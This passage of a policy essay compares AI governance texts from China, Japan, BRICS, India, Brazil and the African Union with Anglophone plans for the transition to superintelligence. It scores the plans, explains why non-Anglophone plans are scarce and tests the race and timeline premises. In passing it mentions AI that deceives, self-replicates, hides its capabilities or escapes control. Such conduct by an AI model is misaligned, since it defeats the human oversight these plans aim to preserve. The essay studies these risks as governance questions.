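Most of this research appears in English, and institutions in rich countries publish much of it. CIGI has received money from the governments of Canada and Ontario and from its founder, the technology businessman Jim Balsillie. When the CIGI paper came out, its two lead authors were students at Cambridge and Harvard. Abungu also coordinates the ILINA Program, which supports African researchers in AI safety, and was affiliated with LawAI, the institute that published the proposal for a joint US–China laboratory.

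The paper is Anglophone in language and institution. Its final section, on mass death, draws almost entirely on Anglophone sources, including Aschenbrenner, so it shouldn't be counted as independent confirmation that misaligned AI is dangerous. The sections on trade, war and culture draw more on the situation of the countries concerned, so it would be unfair to dismiss the whole paper as an import.

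Foreign money probably affects which questions researchers study more than it affects their answers. Funders support work on the problems that worry them, such as extinction or inequality. The 2023 paper gives the example of Open Philanthropy, which it calls by far the leading grant-maker in the field. When Open Philanthropy advertised jobs in AI governance that year, it preferred specialists in the US, the EU, the UK and China, which gave African researchers who wanted its support a good reason to write about US policy.

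Official texts are better evidence of what these countries want, since their own governments negotiated or commissioned them.

### The BRICS statement on AGI

BRICS began with Brazil, Russia, India and China. South Africa joined later, followed by several others, including Indonesia, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. Its leaders agreed a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told them that AI must not become "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires", according to D'Auria's *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*, on the summit's website.

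Much of the statement resembles China's proposals for international order. BRICS leaders want the UN at the centre of AI governance and think every country has the right to develop AI and make its own rules. They call for easier access to "critical components", which presumably include chips, and for more open-source development.

Unlike most official texts from these countries, the statement has a paragraph on AGI. The leaders call for a "prudent approach" and want researchers to develop AGI ethically, so that it speeds up economic growth, especially in developing countries. They worry that a few actors might control it, which could increase inequality and create "new forms of technological dependence".

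The paragraph doesn't cover the possibility of an AGI that nobody controls. Elsewhere the leaders say people should keep ultimate authority over AI, and they mention long-term risks, but they never refer to loss of control. They must have known about the subject, since China's own safety framework had covered it ten months earlier. A group this varied may have agreed only on the danger that worried all its members.

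Concentration of power is a real danger that would remain even if researchers solved alignment. But remedies for it can conflict with remedies for loss of control. Sharing AGI widely would help prevent a monopoly, but it would also create more places where someone could lose control of it. The leaders have come close to the position that poorer countries need highly capable AI in order to develop, a view that Abungu and his co-authors worried about in 2023.

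They also limit their guidelines to civilian AI, which leaves out the second harm in the CIGI paper. Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, the three countries accused of arming the sides in Sudan, are all BRICS members.

In September 2026, the leaders met again in New Delhi and promised to implement the Rio statement. According to webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026), they also called for better access to AI resources, action on potential risks, and fair payment to the owners of work used to train AI. Most of the other passages the article describes cover practical uses, such as managing power grids and preparing for health emergencies.

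### India: guidelines and a summit

India's AI governance guidelines, published in November 2025, put "innovation over restraint". The expert drafting committee saw no need yet for a separate AI law and preferred existing laws and voluntary measures. It listed loss of control among the risks and wanted human oversight to guard against it. It also proposed a national database of AI incidents and a larger role for India's new AI Safety Institute. The guidelines cover more of the problem than the BRICS statement, but they set no level of capability at which stricter rules would apply.

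Three months later, India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the latest in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all signed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) contains no such warning and doesn't mention AGI, frontier models or loss of control. Its passage on security refers only to understanding "potential security aspects", and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration.

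This may have been necessary to win American support. The US had refused to sign the declaration of the previous summit, in Paris. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Delhi summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI", as ThePrint reported, but the US endorsed the text, as did China. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations as signatories, and the total later rose to 91, according to TV BRICS's *Representatives of 91 countries and international organisations sign AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026).

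Almost any government could sign a text with so few commitments, so the number of signatures is little evidence of agreement on frontier risks. It does suggest that governments can agree more easily on access to AI than on limits. In a report on BRICS cooperation, researchers at Fudan University use the Delhi summit as a case study of a "development-first path".

### The African Union and Brazil

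The African Union (AU) adopted its Continental AI Strategy, which runs to 2030, in July 2024. Under the strategy, member states would invest in data centres, skills and local data, and use AI in farming, health care and education. It also covers risks such as bias, disinformation, job losses and damage to African cultures, but has no plan for AI that surpasses people. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments backed a declaration that proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. The fund would expand African computing if governments and investors provided the money.

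African analysts disagree about where to concentrate their efforts. In *Priorities for Africa*, a brief for the Stimson Center in Washington, Tombe and Kilungu argue that global governance won't be enough and that Africa needs stronger national and regional responses. Abungu's group thinks national measures are of limited use. Both are probably right about different problems, since a national law can protect people from police cameras but can't do much about a misaligned AI system in California.

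Brazil has a plan for building AI and a bill for regulating it. The plan, announced in July 2024, set aside 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) over four years. It includes a supercomputer meant to be among the five most powerful in the world, and language models trained on Brazilian data in Portuguese.

The Senate passed the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee took it up in May 2025. The Senate's text requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to test them and manage foreseeable dangers before release. The term comes from European law, but the senators defined it by a model's effect on fundamental rights. A regulator could apply this definition to a model that might kill people, since life is a fundamental right, but it doesn't specify which capabilities to look for or what to do with a system that hides them.

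### What these governments want

Their first demand is for computing power. Africa has 18% of the world's population and less than 1% of its data-centre capacity, according to CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery*, and most of South and Southeast Asia and Latin America depends on infrastructure elsewhere. India has done better than most. By late 2025 its government was offering researchers and start-ups about 38,000 AI chips at subsidised prices, though Elon Musk's xAI had about 200,000 at one site in Memphis.

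They also want AI that works in their own languages, because a farmer in Bihar can't use advice in English. At a forum in June 2026, BRICS science academies discussed building multilingual models and sharing computers and data, as New Kerala's *INSA convenes BRICS Science Academies Forum on AI for sustainable development* (2026) reported. A smaller model that works in the local language may be more useful than a frontier model that doesn't, so these projects don't require anyone to be first to build the most advanced AI.

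A third concern is dependence on foreign suppliers. The US government's decision in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from one of Anthropic's models showed how quickly access could disappear. Buying from China instead would still mean depending on a foreign supplier. Okolo points out that China's AI exports to these regions have grown for a decade, and wants more transparency about whether the systems respect local values and privacy laws.

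Finally, they want a say in decisions. The *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)*, published by El Ciudadano (2026), calls for "greater and more meaningful participation" of developing countries in global decision-making. This is why most of them prefer the UN and some joined WAICO. By contrast, Plan A would make them observers.

### Are these transition plans?

The official texts are arguably development policies rather than plans for the transition to advanced AI. On the six-part test, the AU strategy and the Brazilian plan have dates and named institutions, like China's AI Plus. But none of the official texts estimates how fast capabilities will advance, explains how to keep superhuman systems safe, or provides a fallback. The CIGI paper takes superhuman AI seriously but ends with requests for study groups, policies and coalitions.

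Defenders can reply that any transition must settle who gains and who decides. If AI replaced most human work, Indian programmers and Kenyan call-centre workers would need an income as much as Americans would. Plan A offers other countries a share of the wealth, but the US and China would set the terms. A plan that overlooks what more than 130 countries will accept is incomplete and may fail. Encode Justice (2025), a youth group that campaigns on AI, argues that leaving poorer countries out would give companies places to escape regulation and make international agreements look unfair.

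This reply shows that the Anglophone plans leave something out, but it doesn't turn the development policies into plans for the transition to advanced AI. Fair shares and equal votes are worth having only if AI systems do what people tell them to. A government could get a data centre, a language model and a seat at the UN, and still not know what to ask for when a laboratory reports that its model is improving itself.

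Flexible rules can also conflict with effective limits. *AI and the Global South* (2026), from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, recommends that each country adapt its policies to its own needs. That makes sense for AI in schools or courts, but a limit on training dangerous models would have to be much the same everywhere, or companies could move to wherever it was weakest. Developing countries have accepted common rules before when they helped to write them, so including them in the negotiations might make such a limit possible.

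BRICS leaders said in Rio that they were open to revising their guidelines, so the group could still go further. China takes over the chair in 2027, as Zhang reported in *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026), and it has written more about loss of control than the group has.

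## How scarce are non-Anglophone plans, and why?

The strongest candidates for a non-Anglophone plan come from China and Japan, because the official texts from India, Brazil and Africa don't describe a transition to superhuman AI. None of these candidates fully meets all six parts of the test, though one covers about as much as Plan A. Complete plans are rare in every language, and the detailed ones come from very few places.

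### Scoring the strongest candidates

In the table, "yes" means a specific answer, "partly" means an answer missing something essential, and "no" means hardly any answer. A "yes" doesn't mean the answer would work. "State plans" refers to AI Plus, the Five-Year Plan, the safety framework and the international Action Plan, taken together.

| Candidate | End state | Speed of AI progress | Steps in order | Safety method | Actors and compliance | Fallback |
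|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang's Fudan report | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Wang's plan | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's report | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| China's state plans | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Yamakawa's programme | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh get their "yes" because they propose letting countries suspend hazardous research, restrict its funding and halt dangerous deployments when a catastrophic risk appears. Most of their other answers are about institutions and don't describe a world with superhuman AI. Yamakawa's programme is a fallback in case control fails, but he says little about what to do if symbiosis fails too.

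Wang's plan scores four "yes" and two "partly". Plan A would score the same, with "partly" for its thin answers on American compliance and on the fallback. But Plan A follows particular governments and companies year by year, and Wang's plan doesn't. The scores don't reflect this difference because the test measures only a plan's breadth, so readers have to judge depth separately.

How many plans pass depends on how strict the test is:

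- If every answer must be a "yes", none of the five passes, and neither does Plan A.
- If "partly" is enough, Wang's plan and the World Internet Conference report pass.
- If a plan can also leave out the speed of AI progress, all five pass.
- If the end state doesn't need to include superhuman AI, dozens of national AI strategies become candidates, including Japan's and the African Union's.

A looser test would also admit more Anglophone texts. For example, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would probably pass if partial answers counted. Plans would therefore look less scarce in general, but the gap between English and other languages would not narrow much.

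All three "no" scores are for the speed of AI progress. China's planners give dates for adoption but not for capabilities, and Yamakawa gives an order of events without dates. Yang's team cites predictions by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab that AGI is close, but doesn't build its schedule around them. Without an estimate of speed, nobody can tell whether there will be time to carry out a plan.

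### Counts by region and language

Nobody seems to have counted transition plans by language. The closest counts cover AI ethics guidelines, a much larger and more general category. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, a 2019 paper by Anna Jobin and two colleagues at ETH Zurich, analysed 84 sets of guidelines. The US and UK together produced 34 of them, or 40%. Japan came next, with four. No African or South American country had issued any, except through international organisations.

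Four years later, a mostly Brazilian team led by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa reviewed 200 documents for *Worldwide AI ethics*. The US and UK produced 82 of these, or 41%. China produced 11 and Japan eight, while South America, Africa and Oceania together produced less than 5%.

Both samples depended on which languages the researchers could read. Jobin's team used English, French, German, Greek and Italian, and warned that its results might be biased towards English. Corrêa's team used English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish. Neither team could include untranslated Chinese, Japanese or Korean documents, so the 40% share is probably too high.

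Even so, about 60% of the guidelines these biased searches found came from outside the US and UK. A similar search for transition plans finds almost none from outside those two countries. Language bias alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but it could explain part of it, because governments and companies often translate their guidelines to impress foreigners, while a scholar with an unofficial plan may have no translator.

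Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh quote a UN finding that seven of the 193 member states had joined all seven of the main recent initiatives on AI governance, and that 118 had joined none. At most seven countries could have joined them all, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers. The figure of 118 is more informative, although a country can stay out of a declaration and still have ideas about AI.

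### What an English search misses

All five candidates in the table are available in English, which probably reflects how foreigners find such texts as much as which texts exist.

Non-Anglophone plans are hard to find partly because a search for "superintelligence" may miss work that uses Chinese or Japanese terms for it. Yang's article on superintelligence in a Chinese journal lists two Chinese terms among its keywords, *chaoji zhineng* and *chaoji rengong zhineng*, and Japanese authors write *chochino*. Access is also a problem, because in 2023 CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic writing, cut off many foreign subscribers from dissertations and conference papers.

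English searches miss texts like ShanghaiTech University's *从 AGI 到 ASI* ("From AGI to ASI", 2026). It covers four technical routes from AGI to superintelligence, the obstacles to progress, and the problems of testing and aligning such systems. But it is a review based on research by Google DeepMind, so finding more texts like it would raise the count of Chinese writing on superintelligence while adding few new ideas.

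Several projects translate or summarise Chinese texts for English readers, and each has its own gaps:

| Project | What it covers | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Official plans and policy documents | Most unofficial proposals |
| DigiChina | Laws, official plans and expert commentary on them | Long scholarly works |
| ChinAI | Articles and reports, about one a week | Whatever its readers and its one editor don't choose |
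| Concordia | Policy, research, expert opinion and company practice on AI safety | Proposals about AI that aren't mainly about safety |

Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese texts in his newsletter, ChinAI. In *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, he admits he was wrong to conclude that tests run by CAICT, a government research institute, were becoming narrower. He had missed a detailed assessment of 15 Chinese coding models, two of which CAICT rated high-risk. If a specialist who reads Chinese can miss a published result from a major institute, other foreigners will miss much more.

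Readers can also easily draw the wrong conclusion from a single document. *AI Policy in China*, a talk by Ng based on Concordia's research, describes how the standards committee TC260 twice changed how its documents treated long-term risks in 2024. In February, the committee issued technical guidance asking companies to watch for deception and self-replication. Its draft standard in May left out such risks, and its safety framework in September covered them at length. Someone who had seen only the May draft would have thought the committee wasn't interested in them.

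Official texts are the easiest to find. According to Geopolitechs, the Chinese authorities released their safety framework simultaneously in Chinese and English. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a guide to Chinese opinion by American campaigners, relies partly on official English texts and on DigiChina's translation of the 2017 AI plan. As a result, Chinese thinking may look more official and uniform than it is.

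These projects all cover China, and English readers have much less help following debates in Japanese, Korean or Portuguese. AI can now translate a long report in minutes, so translation is no longer much of an obstacle, but someone still has to know that the report exists and think it worth reading.

### Does the state's plan fill the space?

Some of the remaining explanations imply that few people outside the Anglophone institutions have thought a transition through, while others imply that people have done so but haven't published the results.

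According to the first explanation, a Chinese scholar has little reason to write a national plan when the Party and government already issue one. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) points out that Chinese university presidents are generally Party officials and that research priorities follow national goals. For example, *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026), another Fudan report, starts from the government's Action Plan and surveys what has happened since. If this is typical, scholars mostly haven't developed the ideas that the missing plans would contain, because they have spent their time on the government's questions.

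But Chinese scholars sometimes design whole systems without waiting for the government. Ng describes two expert drafts of a national AI law, one from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and one led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law. Both have special rules for AI systems above a certain size and exemptions for open-source AI. Official plans contain almost nothing about life with superintelligence, which leaves that subject open. The state's plan probably affects what most scholars study, but it hasn't stopped Wang or the Fudan team.

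### Advice to leaders

A Chinese expert with a plan might send it to the leadership instead of publishing it. Officials receive confidential briefings called *neican* ("internal reference" reports), and many Chinese universities count a leader's written comment on one as an academic achievement. Singer and colleagues say that academics are often the main channel for policy ideas and frequently advise senior Party leaders. Xue Lan, for instance, advises the State Council.

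The founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association shows how much can happen out of public view. In late 2024, several groups seemed to be competing to become China's AI safety institute, and some set up websites claiming the role. Nothing was announced for months, and then the association appeared in Paris in February 2025. Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews and studied hundreds of Chinese media and Party documents, but still couldn't establish the association's exact relationship to the government.

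Plans may exist but be secret. This explanation is almost impossible to disprove, which is a good reason not to rely on it too heavily. The indirect evidence is against a complete secret plan. No Chinese agency yet has clear authority to test frontier models, and a leadership that had worked out how to manage superintelligence would presumably have settled that first. Shorter internal papers on parts of the problem seem much more likely.

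Anglophone experts also keep some of their work private. LawAI's *Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the mostly English-language field, estimates that it captures at best 70% of the work on many questions, partly because much of the important work is unpublished. The review doesn't list language among its limitations, so it probably captures a smaller share of the world's work. If both sides have private papers, secrecy explains the gap only to the extent that China has more of them.

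### Is it politically risky to publish such a plan?

A realistic transition scenario has to say who holds power at each stage. Plan A's handover to aligned AI, for example, would bind Chinese leaders as well as American presidents. A scholar in Beijing who wrote this would be proposing that an AI should be able to overrule the Party, which probably explains why nobody at a Chinese university has written such a plan.

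Talking about extinction is evidently much safer. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024 that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated", a few weeks after Xi Jinping had sent him a public letter of praise. In a briefing that MIRI quotes, Zeng Yi warned the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. He also made his case for slowing down in a China Daily interview with Peng Fei, a commentator for the Party's newspaper.

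So the risk, if there is one, comes from writing about political power. The Chinese proposals fit this pattern. Yang's team compares superintelligence to Hobbes's Leviathan, the all-powerful sovereign, but means systems run by multinational technology companies. The team complains that a few "technology oligarchs" have taken decisions about AI away from the public, but doesn't ask whether a government might do the same. Wang does want people to use AI to supervise their governments, but says so in general terms and in English.

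Self-censorship leaves few traces, so this evidence is only suggestive. Yang's team may think that companies are the greater danger, as many Western critics do. But if fear does play a part, it would first keep plans from being published and later leave people with fewer ideas for new ones. People who can't publish or debate a plan have less chance to find its mistakes, and students who never see one are less likely to write their own.

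### Do fewer experts expect superintelligence soon?

Asia's lack of plans doesn't seem to come from a belief that superintelligence is too far away to need one urgently. In 2016, for the best-known survey of researchers by region, a team led by Katja Grace asked 352 researchers, who had all published at one of two leading machine learning conferences, when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 30 years among those who had studied in Asia as undergraduates and 74 among those who had studied in North America. For China and the US, the medians were 28 and 76 years.

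This was long before ChatGPT, so the numbers are of little use as forecasts today. The survey also sampled only people who published at international conferences and grouped them by where they had been undergraduates, so a "Chinese" respondent might have been working in California. In 2023, Grace's team ran a larger survey of 2,778 researchers from around the world, and the overall median forecast was 2047. Neither survey shows a general Asian belief that very capable AI is far off.

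More recent evidence about Chinese opinion is mixed and mostly anecdotal. The policy advisers in Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's 2025 essay mostly doubted that current methods would be enough for AGI, while Zhou Bowen thinks AGI is imminent. In his journal article, Yang writes that some scholars regard superintelligence as a new talking point or a form of entertainment. He thinks dwelling on this leads the debate astray, but he doesn't say how many scholars hold this view.

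The expected date of AGI may also matter less than the expected pace of progress after it. The ShanghaiTech review predicts that the path from AGI to superintelligence will probably be a long series of breakthroughs, driven by AI itself, rather than a single explosion. It predicts that data shortages, energy limits and difficulties with abstract reasoning will slow progress. Someone who believes this can expect AGI within five years and still think governments will have time to adjust as they go.

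In that case, they would want good regulators and a way to revise the rules, much as Xue Lan does, and would see less point in a step-by-step plan. This would explain why an estimate of speed is the part most often missing from the table. It implies that the ideas are missing, though the people who could have developed them might not think they needed them. The weakness of this explanation is that many people in the US and Britain also expect gradual progress, and ShanghaiTech's source for the idea was DeepMind.

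Public attitudes may further reduce demand for such plans. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products and services would do more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans. Urban and educated people are overrepresented in the Chinese sample, so the real gap may be smaller.

### Who pays, and who reads?

Most of the detailed Anglophone plans come from charities. MIRI is a nonprofit, and Axios describes the AI Futures Project as a nonprofit research foundation. Plan A has six main authors, and people with other full-time jobs would find it difficult to write something that long and detailed. Much of the field's money comes from a few donors, above all Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), which has given several hundred million dollars to work on AI risk.

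These donors can't easily create a Chinese equivalent. Since 2017, Chinese law has required foreign charities to find an official sponsor and register with the police, or to get temporary permission through a Chinese partner. An American grant for a scenario about the future of the Chinese state would make Chinese officials suspicious, and probably American officials too.

Money isn't essential for writing a plan, however. Wang worked as an independent researcher. The Fudan team has a university centre behind it, and governments and companies in Japan and Germany have plenty of research money they could spend on this. Funding seems to explain how detailed plans are better than whether they exist. With a few paid colleagues to look for flaws, Wang might have turned these ideas into a much more detailed plan.

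The non-Anglophone plans that do exist also get little attention. Yamakawa posted his programme on LessWrong, where many of the people who write Anglophone plans discuss their work. An archived copy of the page, made at least eight months later, shows a score of 6 from readers' votes, which is low for that site. The only comment was from a collaborator, Yoshinori Okamoto, who told readers about a newer version and a workshop in Pennsylvania. *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto, 2024), the version for Japanese specialists, presents the field as independent of any ideology and open to many disciplines.

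Yamakawa wrote up his programme in English and posted it on a relevant forum, but hardly anyone there responded. Some of the apparent scarcity must therefore come from which plans people cite. The programme's weaknesses may partly explain the lack of response, since it starts by assuming that people will lose control, which many of the forum's readers are working to prevent.

### Comparing countries

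Most of these explanations fit China better than anywhere else. Scholars in Japan, Germany and Brazil can publish what they like about their governments, and no ruling party sets their research priorities. If censorship and secret advice were the main causes, these countries should have produced many more plans than China. They haven't, and the most complete candidate in the table comes from China.

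These countries all lack demand for such plans. Their governments mostly treat AI as an industry to build and regulate, and few people there have jobs that involve planning for superintelligence. This suggests that outside China, plans are scarce mainly because few people have had ideas for them, or at least had time to develop those ideas. In China, the scarcity probably reflects a mixture of some unpublished advice, some political caution and a large body of work on the government's own priorities.

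It's also possible to over-explain the scarcity of non-Anglophone plans, because so few groups are involved. The AI Futures Project and MIRI, which produced the two most complete Anglophone plans, are both based in Berkeley, and their staff know one another and read the same forum. The English-speaking world's apparent lead therefore depends on perhaps a few dozen people in one city. Most American and British universities haven't produced a transition plan either. A single well-funded group in Tokyo or Shanghai could change the comparison within a year or two.

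## Would the premises about a race, a deadline and chips survive equal weighting?

Anglophone plans rely heavily on three premises: the US and China are both racing to superintelligence, it will arrive within years and give whoever builds it a decisive lead, and controlling chips means controlling AI. These premises would look much less settled if the world's traditions counted equally. A few dozen people in one city write most of the detailed plans, so a premise can look like common ground just because they share it. The evidence supports parts of each premise. Companies in both countries are racing, but the Chinese state probably isn't. Fast progress looks more likely than it did a year ago, but a decisive lead is still unproven. Chips give governments a lot of influence over AI, though probably not permanently.

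### How equal weighting works

Suppose a researcher collects 14 plans and checks which of them rely on a certain premise. The numbers here are invented:

| Tradition | Plans | Plans that hold the premise | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anglophone | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Chinese | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Other | 2 | 1 | 50% |

Ten of the 14 plans, or 71%, support the premise when each document counts equally. When each tradition counts equally, support is the average of the three traditions' percentages, (90 + 0 + 50) ÷ 3 = 47%. The change in weighting alone lowers support from a clear majority to just under half.

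Neither figure is the probability that the premise is true. The second is worth calculating because ten plans may not be ten separate opinions. If most Anglophone authors took the premise from the same few essays, their nine plans are closer to one opinion repeated nine times. A sharp drop like this is a reason to look for the argument behind the premise, because the number of planners who accept it is weak evidence.

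With so few texts, the method is also sensitive to single documents. If one of the two Chinese plans adopted the premise, support by tradition would rise from 47% to 63%, while support by document would rise only from 71% to 79%.

### Should every tradition count equally?

A sceptic could doubt that the published plans are sincere, since a government that secretly wanted superintelligence first would have good reason to publish plans about crop breeding. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays on the World AI Conference in Shanghai, illustrates the problem. Heads of Chinese laboratories told Alvin Wang Graylin that nobody in government was pressing them to close their models, while newspapers were reporting that Beijing might restrict exports of the best ones.

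But Anglophone texts have the same problem, since American AI companies benefit when Washington believes that China is racing. It makes sense to check both kinds of text against actions that require giving something up, such as budgets and chip purchases. By that standard, Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 chip are better evidence than speeches.

Chinese writers on AI safety have also read Bostrom and Bengio, so agreement between the Chinese and Anglophone traditions is weaker evidence than it would be if the two had developed independently. Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, says that work at Tsinghua University and at Zeng Yi's institute increasingly resembles that of the American standards centre and the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. This shared background is no reason to discount disagreement, which is more interesting when it comes from someone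 who knows the other side's case. Weibing Wang, for example, had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and still rejected its expectation that a single system would end up in charge.

Plans within a tradition also disagree. Yang's team in Shanghai would let machines vote, while Wang would give them no rights, and "Other" in the table combines Tokyo with Nairobi. The result can change depending on how plans are grouped into traditions. If Chinese officials and Chinese scholars counted as two traditions, with one plan each, support for the premise in the example would fall to 35%. Nobody has a neutral way to group the plans, so the percentages can't settle anything. Counting by document also involves a choice, though, because it gives more weight to the groups that publish more.

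A defender of the Anglophone plans might object that some authors know more than others, and I find this objection the hardest to dismiss. The AI Futures Project draws on direct experience at OpenAI and on conversations with experts at the leading American companies. Astral Codex Ten credits Daniel Kokotajlo with "eerie accuracy" in his forecasts for 2021 to 2025. That record deserves more weight than a trade ministry's press release. But knowledge is specific to a subject. A former OpenAI researcher probably knows more than a Chinese official about how fast models improve, and less about what China's planning ministry wants. So the weights should differ from one premise to the next, and direct evidence, where it exists, should count for more than any author's opinion.

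### Are the US and China both racing to superintelligence?

Anglophone authors think there is a race, though they don't all mean the same one. Hendrycks and colleagues write that governments see AI as a means to military dominance, "stoking a bitter race to maximize AI capabilities". The US government titled its 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. Scher and colleagues want to stop the race. They accept that the US would lose its lead under their agreement, because they think racing towards superintelligence is worse. Plan A instead opens with a race between companies.

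The distinction between companies and states matters because the Chinese challenge to the premise of a race is mostly about the state. In testimony to a US House committee in April, Chan (2026) said that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a general-purpose technology across the economy and that their goal "is not to achieve AGI". Kristy Loke, writing with Graylin and Triolo about Xi's speech in Shanghai, argues that by putting openness at the centre, Beijing implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months at the frontier decides everything. The main official texts from Japan, India, Brazil and the African Union don't describe a race to superintelligence either, so the premise would be in doubt if each tradition counted equally.

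At least some Chinese companies, though, are still trying to build AGI. Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, writes in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* that the country "has not abandoned the frontier race". It mentions a July memo in which Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, recommitted his staff to building AGI. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. AI that could do human work could also do AI research, so a laboratory might reach superintelligence without aiming for it, even though its goal sounds more modest than the talk of superintelligence in California.

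Company and state are also getting harder to separate. Graylin reports that DeepSeek, whose founder wants to build AGI, is now partly owned by the Chinese state, and that its valuation depends partly on expected state support. This doesn't make AGI a national target.

Some English-language writers also reject the premise. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what leading in AI would mean, including which capabilities a country would lead in, by how much, and for how long. He thinks the US can't simply stop while China continues, but he doubts that anyone has shown how a small advantage in models becomes military domination. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, warns that American efforts to slow Chinese AI could start a conflict and wreck progress towards common safety rules.

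A premise like this can also be self-fulfilling. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states compete for security in a dangerous world, even when they don't want to dominate. If that's right, Beijing could start racing for superintelligence simply because it believes Washington will use it against China, and a document called *Winning the Race* makes that easier to believe.

The premise of a race is well supported for companies in both countries and for the way Washington talks, but weak for the Chinese state. That weakens the case for American dominance plans most, because if China's government isn't racing, the US can be more cautious than those plans allow. It weakens Plan A less, because Plan A needs Beijing to agree to inspections and a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. A government mainly interested in adopting AI might not object to a ceiling that still left it with very capable systems.

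Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal to pace AI development if the deal would keep it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. His first point fits the Chinese texts well. The threat seems riskier, since a leadership that associates weakness with foreign coercion might respond by trying harder to catch up.

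### Will superintelligence arrive within years?

The AI Futures Project expects companies to build AI smarter than people "within the next 1 to 10 years", and in its scenario superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless governments step in. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on protecting such a project from spies and saboteurs, starts from private laboratories' belief that they are about to develop superintelligence and adds that they could be right.

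The ShanghaiTech review, the Japanese cabinet's economic forecasts and the Chinese policy advisers whom Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke described in 2025 all point to slower change.

Recent progress is evidence against the expectation of slow change. One common measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), updated in September, fits a trend to these data and finds that this length doubles every 5.5 months for the best closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. Even at the slower rate, it more than quadruples each year.

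People inside the companies have noticed the change too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says AI has been "advancing drastically fast" since about the summer. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) concludes that developers must slow down so that safety work can keep up. Companies rarely ask to go slower, but this request isn't testimony against interest, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds point out that it comes with a demand for tighter controls on China, which would protect the American lead while everyone paced themselves. Amodei may still be right about the speed.

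Equal weighting would weaken the premise about a deadline less than one might expect. Early dates also have prominent supporters outside the Anglophone world, including Zhou Bowen in Shanghai and the president of the European Commission. The traditions differ in how much they have planned around an early date. An exact year like 2030 is still guesswork, but a government whose policy is safe only if superintelligence takes decades is making a bad bet.

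### The Anglophone dissenters

The best-known English-language challenge to these premises is about what happens after the technology works. In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology* by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The paper compares AI to electricity and the internet, as an alternative to seeing it as a potential superintelligence.

Their newer statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), gives more weight to the possibility of rapid progress. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. They classify people by whether they take two things seriously: AI's power to transform society, and the obstacles between a new capability and its effects. They call people who take only the first seriously "technological determinists", and include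 many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics in this group. People who take only the second seriously tend to defend existing professions and rules. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously, and think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast AI transforms society.

In an example from medicine, Kapoor and colleagues describe a determinist who expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly. A critic replies that the slow part is clinical trials, which take years, rather than discovering drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the critic and ask how to make trials faster, for instance by doing more testing on computers.

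This is close to the thinking behind AI Plus. Chinese planners also treat AI as a general-purpose technology, expect most of its value to come from use, and focus on getting factories, hospitals and schools to change. But the State Council sets adoption targets, while Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions and make society more resilient. American academics and Chinese planners have little incentive to agree with each other, so their agreement on the importance of adoption is stronger evidence than another paper from either group would be. It also means that the disagreement isn't simply between China and the West.

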